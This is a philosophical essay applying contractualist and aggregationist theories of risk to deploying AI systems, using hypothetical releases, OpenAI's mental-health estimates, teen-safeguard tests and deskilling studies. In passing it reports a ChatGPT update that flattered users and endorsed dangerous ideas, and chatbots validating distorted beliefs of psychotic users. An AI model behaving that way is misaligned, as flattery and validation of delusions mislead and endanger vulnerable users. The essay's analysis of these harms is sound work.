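Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level at which one describes the world. Suppose a coin lands heads if the force of the toss is between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, and tails if it is between 0.18349 and 0.18352. Physics then fixes the result of each exact toss. But people can't choose to toss a coin with an exact force. They can only choose to toss it, and no one could predict from a complete history of people and coins how it will land. He argues that since morality guides choices people can make, the relevant chances are those at the level of people and their actions.

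This reply also lets him permit driving, flying and building, because no description of the world at that level settles in advance who will die in an accident. A lethal allergic reaction is different because someone with the allergy was always going to react. The view therefore makes the biological mechanism of a vaccine morally important, since people it kills through random mutation count as luckless, while people it kills through a genetic predisposition count as doomed.

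But a gene is also a microscopic fact. If a gene counts as settling a person's fate and the precise force of a coin toss does not, there must be some reason for the difference. One possible reason is that doctors can test for a gene, whereas nobody can measure a toss before making it. The distinction would then depend on what people can find out, which is closer to Frick's view than Steuwer would want.

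The problem is more acute for software. Two versions of Release A could select their victims using a random-number generator, whose output follows entirely from a starting number. In one, the developer stores the starting number before release, so a list of the victims already exists in coded form. In the other, the system draws the number from a physical source of noise a second after release. On the objective ex ante view, the strongest complaint is 40 years against the first and 2.1 minutes against the second, although no user could tell them apart. Steuwer could accept this, as he does for the pilots, but it makes a one-second difference in timing matter a great deal morally.

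Another objection to Steuwer's view is that it would still protect Bob Johnson's leg if the roulette wheel in the sky released ten balls instead of one, and ten people would die. Steuwer replies that each Californian would face a risk of only 1 in 4 million. A Californian could not refuse to call an ambulance for Johnson just because it had that same chance of skidding and killing her. If she may not put her own safety first, he argues, she cannot complain when the government doesn't do so on her behalf. He accepts that contractualism must give way once enough lives are at stake, as rights may when respecting them would be catastrophic.

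### When a developer has to look

Frick's case of the costly test limits, but does not remove, the developer's reason not to look for the ten users in Release B. In a passage that Rüger quotes, Frick excuses the doctors from testing because of "justifiable limits on the resources we can be expected to expend". This implies that they would have a duty to run a test that needed fewer resources.

One way to set the limit is to treat the test as another decision that the developer must justify to each user. Suppose a test would identify everyone in the hidden group, and the developer could then exclude them. As far as anyone knows, the test spares each user an expected loss of 2.1 minutes. It also gives each user a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the hour that the system would have saved her, which is an expected loss of 3.6 seconds. So the test improves every user's prospects if it takes less than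 about two minutes per user. Across 100 million users, that is more than three million hours, enough for a very thorough search. If a developer skipped a test that took less time than this, every user would have a complaint, including the 99.9% who were never in danger.

The calculation changes if the developer has to release the system to everyone or to nobody, perhaps because people can use it without an account and ignore warnings. Once the developer knows who is vulnerable, it must withhold the system, because each vulnerable user's expected loss of 35 hours outweighs the hour that each of the others would gain. Before the test, each user expects a net gain of about 58 minutes if the system is released untested and nothing if it is withheld. Every user therefore has better prospects if the developer doesn't run the test. An ex ante view based on epistemic probability then implies that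 the developer should remain ignorant, not just that it may, even for the sake of the vulnerable users whom this endangers.

Steuwer's view avoids this result because identifying the victims does not change their complaints. But it has a problem when the developer doesn't know how the harm comes about, since he thinks evidence about the mechanism should influence the decision. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that deaths would occur by chance, as in Release A, and thinks there is a 1% probability that they are predetermined, as in Release B. If it multiplies the possible doomed user's complaint by that 1%, her complaint is still equivalent to losing nearly five months of life. It would fall below an hour only if the probability that anyone is doomed were less than 1 in 350,000. Few developers could be that sure, so the view might forbid most large releases in practice, even though it was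 designed to permit ordinary risks.

A chatbot user's condition may be fixed before the conversation starts, but the conversation itself is partly random because language models usually generate text with some randomness. The hidden group is therefore a better model of such harm than Release A or Release B.

### What OpenAI's estimates measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some idea of how large such groups might be. It estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Daily Aus, so these rates correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap,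 so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and analysed real conversations. It warned that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly, and that later figures may not be comparable. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that OpenAI was claiming over a billion weekly users by September 2026. For a billion users, the 2025 rates would give about 700,000 and 1.5 million people, but the rates may have changed along with the system and its users.

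Screening for a rare condition also produces many false positives. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are vulnerable, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag 90 vulnerable users and about 100 who are not, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

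Such a detector is still very useful. A flagged user has a 47% chance of being vulnerable, which puts her risk of death at about 1 in 21,000. For everyone else the risk falls to about 1 in 100 million. A safeguard that took each user five minutes a year was not worthwhile for the average user of Release A. For a flagged user, whose expected loss is about 17 hours, it would be worthwhile even if it took her a working day. If the safeguard worked perfectly and were applied only to flagged users, it would prevent nine of the ten expected deaths while inconveniencing only about 190,000 people.

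The detector also shows that identification is a matter of degree. The developer may not know a flagged user's name or whether she is really vulnerable, but it can no longer tell her that her risk is 1 in 10 million. Steuwer points out that Frick does not discuss what it takes to identify someone. When software scores every user, the natural answer is that each user's complaint should reflect her own score, however the company averages its results.

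OpenAI's figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many people experience psychosis or suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some of those in the 0.15% may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already in crisis. Estimating the harm would require knowing how the same people would have fared without it. If a system helped some of them and harmed others, the weekly percentages could stay the same. OpenAI also estimated that an update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, but not every such response injures someone, so harm may not have fallen by the same proportion.

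The percentages are more useful for calculating how much an average could understate some users' risk. If Release A's hypothetical average risk of 1 in 10 million fell entirely on 0.15% of users, each of them would face a risk of 1 in 15,000. If it fell entirely on 0.07%, each would face a risk of 1 in 7,000.

Evidence about causation is still thin, although several families have sued OpenAI over particular deaths. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical center, where 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode. The study suggests that such patients may be especially vulnerable to chatbots that validate distorted beliefs. The percentage alone cannot establish this, because people who are becoming psychotic may also use chatbots more, or use them differently. If these patients are more vulnerable, screening for the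 risk would be hard, because someone entering her first episode usually has no diagnosis to disclose. Neither she nor the developer would know beforehand that she was at higher risk.

### Safeguards for teenagers

Age should be easier to establish than a future illness, but the safeguards that depend on it have performed poorly in tests. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17 that includes alerts to parents who have linked their accounts to their children's. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch.

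Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the Youth AI Safety Institute considered warranted. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

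Two alerts in 450 prompts does not measure how many teenagers in danger the system misses, because the testers chose the prompts and one serious conversation can contain many of them. Waiting for a pattern to build up may be meant to avoid false alarms, but it protects a teenager in a sudden crisis less well than one who has been confiding in ChatGPT for weeks.

The protections also depend on recognising who is a teenager. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as usage patterns, conversation topics and the age a user states. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged this. A developer in this position has the information that would place the user in a higher-risk group, so it can hardly plead ignorance if its systems don't act on it.

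In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional feature that lets adult users name one trusted person. If automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm, OpenAI may notify that person. Human review can filter out false alarms, but it takes time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages. The feature also doesn't help users who never turn it on because they don't expect to need it.

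### Finding a group through reports

Evaluators will discover some vulnerable groups only after release. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, by Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), proposes letting people who use an AI system, or those close to them, report problems to a body that looks for patterns and acts on them. The proposal is partly modelled on the American system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. Doctors first noticed that myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, seemed common after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of the reports showed that the elevated risk was limited to younger men. The paper argues that analysts could have confirmed this sooner by breaking the reports down by demographic group.

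Suppose an AI system leads to ten extra deaths in a year among 100,000 vulnerable users, all from a cause that normally kills 1 in 10,000 people a year. Among all 100 million users, one would expect 10,000 deaths from that cause anyway, give or take about 100, so ten more would not be noticeable. Among the vulnerable users, one would expect ten deaths and find about 20, and the probability of at least 20 by chance is about 1 in 300.

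That would be strong evidence if analysts had suspected this group from the start. But if they search 1,000 groups of the same size, they should expect three or four such results by chance. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a method that tests for groups with disproportionate harm as each report arrives and corrects for the number of groups it examines. On data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, it found groups already known to suffer disproportionate harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed them.

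The method also needs an assumption about how reporting rates differ between groups. If bereaved families in one group were twice as likely to report a death as families elsewhere, reported deaths in that group would double even if its members faced no extra danger. Analysts therefore have to assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ, or check some reports independently. They also can't find a group unless its shared features appear in the reports. If a form records age and sex but not medical history, they won't find a group with an unrecognised illness.

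Social media is a poor way to detect harms concentrated in a small share of users. In April 2025, users complained online that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. But Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected people of all kinds and produced examples that were easy to share. A failure that harms a small share of users over several weeks of private conversation may never attract similar attention.

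It also matters who collects the reports. A developer knows the most about its system and can change it directly, but Dai and colleagues note that it may also ignore the results. An outside body has less information but can apply legal or public pressure. It also has less reason to avoid learning who is at risk. If reports revealed the hidden group, the developer would have to justify continuing the service to people who each stood to lose 35 hours of life for the sake of one hour saved, and it could no longer do so by citing the average across all users.

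## Grave harm to a few and slight harm to very many

Release A kills about ten of its 100 million users, while Release D takes about two minutes from each of them. Someone who accepts full aggregation adds up all losses to different people, however small. Measured in lost time, both releases take 400 years from users, so she finds them equally bad. If Release D took one more second from each user, she would have to prefer Release A, which kills ten people, because the extra 100 million seconds would add more than three years to Release D's total loss.

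Many people refuse to make this trade, because nobody in Release D loses more time than it takes to wait for a lift.

The best-known example of this reaction is Scanlon's Transmitter Room case, in which we can free Jones from painful electric shocks only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay on choosing between charities, explains why contractualism favors freeing him. Jones has a far stronger reason to reject a rule that leaves him in pain than any one viewer has to reject a rule that frees him. Viewers cannot pool their reasons, so it makes no difference whether a million or a billion are watching.

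Death versus Headaches is closer to the comparison between the two releases. In this case, we can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. A utilitarian needs to know how many headaches there are, as Rüger points out, but a contractualist saves Ann whatever the number.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, pairs this case with a choice between saving a young adult's life and preventing many cases of paraplegia. He reports an online survey in which Rüger asked 532 people about both cases, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophers' mailing list.

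| Position | Can enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death? | Can enough headaches outweigh a death? | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Yes | Yes | 4.1% |
| Limited aggregation | Yes | No | 63.9% |
| No aggregation | No | No | 31.2% |

The other 0.8% thought that headaches could outweigh a death but paraplegia could not. Voorhoeve warns that people interested in aggregation were probably overrepresented, so the survey is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. It does show that full aggregation is unpopular even among people who know the arguments for it.

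### Adding up every loss

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that we could permissibly kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough finite number of headaches. He calls this conclusion "life for headaches", and almost everyone in the survey rejected it.

He argues for it with a chain of comparisons. Billions of headaches are surely worse than one mildly sprained ankle, so it would be absurd to think that anything worse than a headache is worse than any number of headaches. Enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. The comparisons continue through increasingly serious injuries, until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If every comparison holds and "worse than" is transitive, then enough headaches are worse than a death.

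One way to resist the argument is to reject one of the comparisons in the chain. The most natural one to reject is between death and the next most serious harm, but then one death would have to be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Another way is to deny that "better than" is transitive. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley with three buttons, which would kill one person, break a million people's legs or give ten billion people a mild headache. Suppose the driver thinks one death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whichever button he presses, he will think another would have been better.

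The chain proves only that some number of headaches is large enough. If each link required 1,000 times as many people as the one before, a chain of ten links would end with 10^30 headaches, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. One could therefore accept the argument and still think that ten deaths are worse than two minutes lost by each of 100 million users. A full aggregationist who measures everything in lost time can't hold this view, because at her rate two minutes lost by each of ten million users balances one death. She could choose a different rate, but at any fixed rate, some number of users losing two minutes each would outweigh any number of deaths.

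### Comparing people one at a time

Strict contractualists avoid this conclusion by comparing individual people's claims without ever combining them. But the same rule prevents them from adding up serious injuries. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, objects that they cannot prioritise saving a million people from one broken leg each over saving one person from two broken legs. A developer who followed this rule would repair a fault certain to kill one known user before a fault certain to paralyse 50,000.

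Scanlon's tie-breaker, which is to count the people with equally strong complaints, doesn't help here because death is worse than paralysis. Rethink Priorities suggests extending it. Suppose we can save either Nora from death or one other person from paraplegia. We should save Nora. If a second person also faces paraplegia, simply saving Nora would treat the case as if he weren't there, so we owe him some response, perhaps a lottery weighted heavily in Nora's favour. Each further person has the same complaint, and eventually the only acceptable response is to save the larger group.

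There is no obvious reason for this argument to stop at paraplegia, since one could add people with paper cuts one at a time in the same way. Rethink Priorities excludes paper cuts as "irrelevant utilities", Kamm's term for benefits too small to affect whom we should save. That seems sensible, but comparing people one at a time doesn't explain how small a harm must be to be excluded, so one needs a theory of limited aggregation.

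### Counting only serious enough losses

Under limited aggregation, smaller losses count against a larger one only if they are serious enough in comparison. Kamm, Larry Temkin and Voorhoeve all defend versions of this view. Voorhoeve notes that Scanlon also defended one in 1998, so the strict form of contractualism goes further than Scanlon did.

The most discussed version is Aggregate Relevant Claims, which Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, first defended. It has three main steps:

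1. Each person has a claim to help, which is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be.
2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
3. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

On Voorhoeve's view, whether a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one depends on how much concern for oneself is morally permissible. Someone about to become paraplegic may use his own resources to prevent it, even if he could use them to save a stranger's life. His claim is therefore relevant to a claim against death, and enough claims like his can outweigh it. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so claims to avoid headaches are not relevant to a claim against death and cannot outweigh it, however many there are.

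By this test, two lost minutes are clearly irrelevant to a death. If ten known people would otherwise die, a limited aggregationist would choose Release D even if it had eight billion users. But if Release D caused each user to lose a leg, the users' claims would be relevant and would easily outweigh the ten deaths.

The most serious objection to limited aggregation is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody intends to take. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* discusses a case in which we can either save one person's life or help one of three increasingly large groups, whose members will each lose a leg, lose a finger or have a headache. Each harm counts against the next most serious one, but not against anything worse. While we can save the dying person, the fingers do not count, and we should save the legs. If we can no longer save that person, the fingers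 do count, and we should save them instead.

John Halstead concludes that a limited aggregationist should pay to find out whether she could save the dying person, even though she knows she wouldn't save him. Mann's *The relevance view* defends Voorhoeve's position against Patrick Tomlin's related charge that it violates plausible consistency requirements.

Lazar's own version avoids Halstead's example but has a similar problem. If only legs, fingers and headaches are at stake, in suitable numbers, Lazar would prevent the headaches. If the fingers could no longer be saved, he would save the legs instead. Lazar answers that our choices also express attitudes towards the people we don't help, so the presence of people who may lose fingers changes the situation. This may be right, but it would be awkward for a developer comparing three designs, because dropping one it had already decided against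 could reverse its ranking of the other two. The developer would then have to explain the reversal to the users who lost out.

### How small accepted risks become deaths

The cases so far involve harms that are certain. Risk makes it much harder to refuse the trade between lives and minor losses, because people make such trades for themselves all the time. In Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, the argument has two premises:

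1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each face a one in a million risk of death.
2. It is better that five million people each face this risk than that each has a moderate headache for a day.

The first premise seems right because we would expect five of the five million people to die, and the chance that nobody dies is only about 0.7%. The second is plausible because someone with a headache may sensibly drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller, even though driving carries a small risk of death. Together the premises imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

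This version relies on comparing outcomes as better or worse overall, which many contractualists refuse to do. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, therefore restates the argument in terms of what we may do. A victim has swallowed poison that will cause a headache and then death. One antidote is certain to save her life but does nothing for the headache. The other will almost certainly cure both, but has a one in a billion chance of doing nothing. The argument runs:

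1. You may give one victim the risky antidote.
2. If you may give it to one victim, you may give it to each of any number of victims, one after another.
3. If you give it to enough people, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die and the rest will be spared a headache.
4. If it is wrong to bring about a particular distribution of harms and benefits, it is also wrong to make that distribution nearly certain.
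5. Therefore you may let one person die to spare 999,999,999 others a headache.

Anyone who would save Ann in Death versus Headaches has to reject one of the steps. Dougherty does not say whether we should give up our tolerance of small risks or our refusal to let someone die to prevent headaches, and admits that he has found no satisfactory solution.

The second step may look like the weakest. Derek Parfit thought that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it affects very many people or when we take it many times. Dougherty replies with the example of someone who leaves home and wonders whether the gas is still on. Whether they should go back today depends on today's risk and inconvenience, not on how often the question will come up. If taking a thousand such risks isn't worth a thousand small conveniences, taking one isn't worth one convenience.

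The reply assumes that the risks do not affect one another. In another of Dougherty's cases, a lifeboat has a 1 in 100 million chance of sinking with one child aboard, and the chance doubles with every additional child. Directing one child to it might be fine even though directing a third is not. Release A is like the antidote, since new users do not increase the danger to existing ones, but an AI system whose faults grew worse with use would be like the lifeboat.

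The safeguard that would remove Release A's fault would also take five minutes of each user's time. A developer that left it out would make the trade in a single decision. About ten users would die, and the users would together save about 950 years, or five minutes each.

An ex ante contractualist would allow the safeguard to be left out, while an ex post contractualist would require it. If ten known users were going to die without the safeguard, both would require it. A full aggregationist would leave it out in either case.

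Dougherty considers the ex ante position as a way out of the puzzle but doubts that it has a good rationale. If someone dies, it is not obvious why it should matter morally that the risk was once in her interest. The usual reply, that each user would have asked for the risk herself, is strongest when the people who take the risk also benefit.

Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues against using one model of risk for every case. The ex ante model is appropriate where people whose interests might turn out to conflict have a duty to waive their claims for one another's sake, because their claims then align. For Release A, the question would be whether a user has a duty to accept a tiny risk so that others can save five minutes. That is far from clear, though she might well agree to the risk for her own benefit.

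### Limited aggregation under risk

The problem is harder for limited aggregation when one person bears the risk and another receives the benefit. Horton argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) that no partially aggregative view can be adequate and that the only plausible response is to accept full aggregation. Wu uses three cases to set out the argument in *Aggregation and Reductio*.

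In the first case, you can cure one person's headache by snapping your fingers, but doing so creates an astronomically small chance that somebody else will die. You may do it, and perhaps you ought to, just as you may drive to fetch someone an aspirin. In the second case, snapping your fingers cures an astronomical number of headaches but kills one randomly chosen person, and a limited aggregationist says you may not do it.

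In the third case, you walk down a long corridor with a button between each pair of rooms. Pressing a button cures a headache in the room on the left and gives the person on the right one ticket in a lottery. When you reach the end, someone draws a ticket and its holder is killed. Each press seems exactly like snapping your fingers in the first case, but pressing every button has the same result as snapping them in the second.

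Wu distinguishes three forms of the argument, all of which a limited aggregationist has to answer. In the first, permission to press each button implies permission to press them all. In the second, a requirement to press each button implies a requirement to press them all. In the third, a requirement to press each button implies permission to press them all.

A developer could face a similar series of choices. Suppose that switching on a feature for one user saves her five minutes but exposes another user to a 1 in 10 million risk of death. Considered alone, the risk seems negligible. If the developer switches the feature on for 100 million users, it should expect about ten deaths, while no one gains more than five minutes.

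Whether Horton's contradiction arises depends on how the limited aggregationist treats risk. If she evaluates claims ex ante, she can allow you to press all the buttons, because no particular person in the rooms on the right faces more than a tiny risk. But then she must also allow you to snap your fingers in the second case, where somebody is certain to die so that others are spared headaches, because her view now protects a life against headaches only when the victim can be identified.

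Francis imagines a choice between saving one man's left hand and saving the lives of a trillion people, whom a lottery will choose from a population of a quintillion. Each member of the population has only a one in a million risk of death, which is presumably irrelevant when compared with the certain loss of a hand. An ex ante limited aggregationist would therefore have to save the hand. Francis calls this a reductio and proposes that the weight of a person's claim should still depend on how likely she is to suffer the harm, but its relevance should depend on how serious the harm would be.

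In *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, Steuwer (2021) raises a problem for a version of ex post limited aggregation that considers the claims people would have in each possible outcome. The evaluator must decide whether a small claim in one outcome has to be relevant only to the other claims in that outcome, or also to claims in other outcomes. Steuwer argues that neither rule is plausible.

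Suppose a rescue mission has a 99% chance of saving a trapped miner, and the same money could instead cure sore throats, each a millionth as bad as her death. If a harm's relevance depends only on the competing claims in the same outcome, the sore throats count in the 1% of cases where the rescue would fail, and curing about 100 million of them would outweigh a 99% chance of saving her life. But if her possible death made sore throats irrelevant in every outcome, even a one in a billion chance of saving her would take priority over curing any number of them.

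This difficulty matters much less for the safeguard in Release A. The users' lost minutes would count only if nobody died, which has a probability of 1 in 22,000. Their total of 950 years, multiplied by that probability, is about 16 days, while the expected loss from deaths is 400 years, so an ex post limited aggregationist who used the narrower rule would still install the safeguard.

Wu's reply to Horton is that risk is not really to blame, since the same kind of conflict arises when every outcome is certain. Suppose a limited aggregationist prefers saving 20 arms to saving one life, and 20 fingers to one arm, but would save a life rather than any number of fingers. She knows that she will face three choices:

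| Day | She saves | She could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

By Wednesday she has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, when she could have saved exactly twice as many of each.

Wu concludes that a limited aggregationist must deny that a series of individually permissible choices is always permissible as a whole. Ordinary preferences lend this denial some support. Someone may reasonably choose tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, and coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday, because a dollar is too little to settle her choice between the drinks. Neither choice was a mistake, but if she had chosen the other option each day, she would have had both drinks and two dollars.

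That makes the principle Horton needs less secure, but it doesn't make the result of the rescues much easier to accept. The tea drinker loses two dollars, whereas the rescuer leaves a life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers unsaved for no gain, and she could have foreseen this on Monday. A developer that releases many features would have the same reason to evaluate them as a package. It could approve each one because its risk is tiny and still find that the package causes deaths while only saving users minutes.

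Lazar tries to keep limited aggregation usable by accepting some long series of choices that bring small benefits but together will probably cause a death. For example, people plant trees beside highways because they look pleasant, although over the years a driver will probably die by hitting one. Lazar thinks a plausible theory must sometimes permit such a series even when a death is very likely, and ends up combining the ex ante and ex post perspectives. A limited aggregationist who agrees can still refuse to let a known person die to prevent headaches, but can no longer say that preventing headaches never outweighs a death that is almost certain to happen.

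### Measured losses of skill and company

Release D is artificially simple because every user loses the same two minutes. Researchers who study diffuse effects of AI usually report averages, but a limited aggregationist would need to know how serious the loss is for each person.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect polyps. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

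The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes may explain some of the fall. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 before. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

If AI did cause the fall, it made doctors slightly worse at one task when working without AI, but the serious harm to patients would fall on a few. Over 100,000 colonoscopies without AI, a fall of six percentage points means doctors find adenomas in 6,000 fewer patients. Most adenomas never become cancer, so most of these patients would lose nothing, but a few could lose decades of life. Reporting only the average loss of skill would make the result look like Release D, when for patients it is closer to Release A.

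A randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives firmer evidence that AI can affect skill, although it concerns learning rather than forgetting. In the experiment, 52 software developers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

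The average combines very different scores from developers who used the assistant in different ways. Those who handed most of the work to it typically scored below 40%, while those who used it to understand the material scored 65% or more. The developers chose these approaches themselves, so the comparison doesn't prove that the approach caused the difference. The experiment also tested them soon after a single session, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last.

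*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early trial on chatbot use and loneliness, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, socialise less with other people and depend more on the chatbot emotionally.

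However, the trial did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, so heavy use could be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how they would have fared without one. It is better evidence about the effects of different voices and topics than about the effect of releasing ChatGPT.

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect would not settle the moral question, because it would not show how the harm was distributed. If average loneliness rose by 0.01 points on some scale, every user might be slightly lonelier, or one in 100 might be lonelier by a full point. A limited aggregationist could disregard the first outcome when a life was at stake but might have to count the second.

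A trial of this size would also probably miss rare but serious harm. If a chatbot gravely harmed one user in 10,000 over four weeks, the chance of seeing even one case among 981 participants would be about 9%. Among 100 million users, the same rate of harm would gravely affect 10,000 people.

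## Harms that strike users separately or all at once

Average figures also leave out whether users come to harm separately or together. Releases A and C give each user the same prospect and have the same expected number of deaths. But Release A will almost certainly kill somebody because its risks are independent, whereas Release C will almost certainly kill nobody because its risk comes from a single shared failure.

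Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it has the same average but is more spread out. Release C is far more catastrophic than Release A in this sense, because C's only possible death tolls are zero and 100 million. An evaluator is averse to catastrophe if she prefers the less spread-out of two such distributions, and accepting of it if she prefers the other.

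Utilitarians and both kinds of prioritarian are neutral between the two releases, because their formulas add up a separate term for each person. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral for a similar reason. At the value of about $8 million per life that the US Environmental Protection Agency used when Rheinberger and Treich wrote, ten expected deaths cost about $80 million in either release.

### Why equality favours a common fate

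An evaluator who uses Fleurbaey's criterion can tell the two releases apart, because she takes the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent, which depends on everyone's fate at once. Let f be the square root, and let each user's utility be 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. If a fraction d of users die, the average of f is 1 − d, so the equally distributed equivalent is (1 − d)². Compared with everyone living, the loss is

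1 − (1 − d)² = 2d − d².

In Release A, d is close to 1 in 10 million, so the expected loss is about 2 in 10 million. In Release C, d is 1 with probability 1 in 10 million and otherwise 0, so the expected loss is 1 in 10 million. Release A is about twice as bad because half of its loss comes from the inequality between the ten users who die and the rest, while Release C creates no inequality among users.

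The same pattern appears with two people who each have a 50% risk of death. The expected loss is 0.75 if exactly one of them will die, 0.625 if their risks are independent, and 0.5 if either both die or both survive. Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is worse than one that may well spare everyone.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a more personal reason for preferring a common fate. A family of four has to fly and can choose among four aircraft. One is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person's risk is one in four however they split up. If they fly separately, one of them will die and three will grieve. If they fly together, they will probably all survive, and if they don't, none will be left to grieve. Schelling thought they should fly together.

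The more an evaluator cares about equality, the more expected deaths she will accept to ensure that users all live or all die together. With the square root, she would still prefer Release C if its chance of killing everyone were almost twice as high, which would mean almost 20 expected deaths. With the cube root, that chance could be almost three times as high. Fleurbaey also describes an extreme version that gives absolute priority to whoever ends up worst off. Somebody is almost certain to die in Release A, so this version implies, very implausibly, that a 99% chance of killing all 100 million users would be better.

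With the square root, the preference almost disappears once she counts people who do not use the system. Suppose the world has eight billion people and every non-user has a utility of 1. The failure in Release C would kill one person in 80 and create large inequality between users and everyone else. The expected loss is 2.50 in a billion for Release A and 2.48 in a billion for Release C, a difference of less than 1%. Fleurbaey intends the population to include everyone relevant, so this calculation seems more faithful to his approach. A strong preference for a common fate would remain only for failures that threaten most of humanity, the cases in which many people find that preference least acceptable.

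### Keeney's conflict between equal risks and small accidents

In 1980, Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for spreading risk equally conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. If we instead give each an independent 50% risk, their risks are equal and the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 25% chance that both will die.

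More generally, suppose two people have independent risks p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is larger, and we shift an amount δ from the first person to the second. The chance that both die changes from p₁p₂ to

(p₁ − δ)(p₂ + δ) = p₁p₂ + δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ).

Shifting risk from one person to another makes their risks more equal as long as the second person does not end up with more risk than the first had originally. Keeney concluded that anyone who judges options by the number of deaths and favours equal risks must prefer more variable death tolls.

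The same conflict arises between Release A and Release B, which kills exactly ten users. Someone who cared only about avoiding large death tolls would choose Release B, dooming ten particular users rather than giving everyone an equal, independent risk. Hammerton and colleagues tested a small version of this choice in a 1982 note, also titled *Equity and Public Risk*. Of 118 people, 100 approved of sacrificing one unidentified person in a group of 100 instead of giving each member an independent 1 in 100 risk. But when other researchers repeated the test, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. With 100 million users the conflict hardly matters, because Release A will very probably kill between five and fifteen.

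Keeney's result also assumes that the risks are independent. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, their risks are equal but they cannot both die. The giant roulette wheel in Otsuka's example likewise gives forty million Californians equal but dependent risks. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017), Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich extend Keeney's analysis to dependent risks. They show that when two people's individual risks stay fixed, the distribution of deaths becomes more catastrophic if and only if the correlation between those risks increases. Making risks more equal can therefore make a situation less catastrophic if it also reduces the correlation enough.

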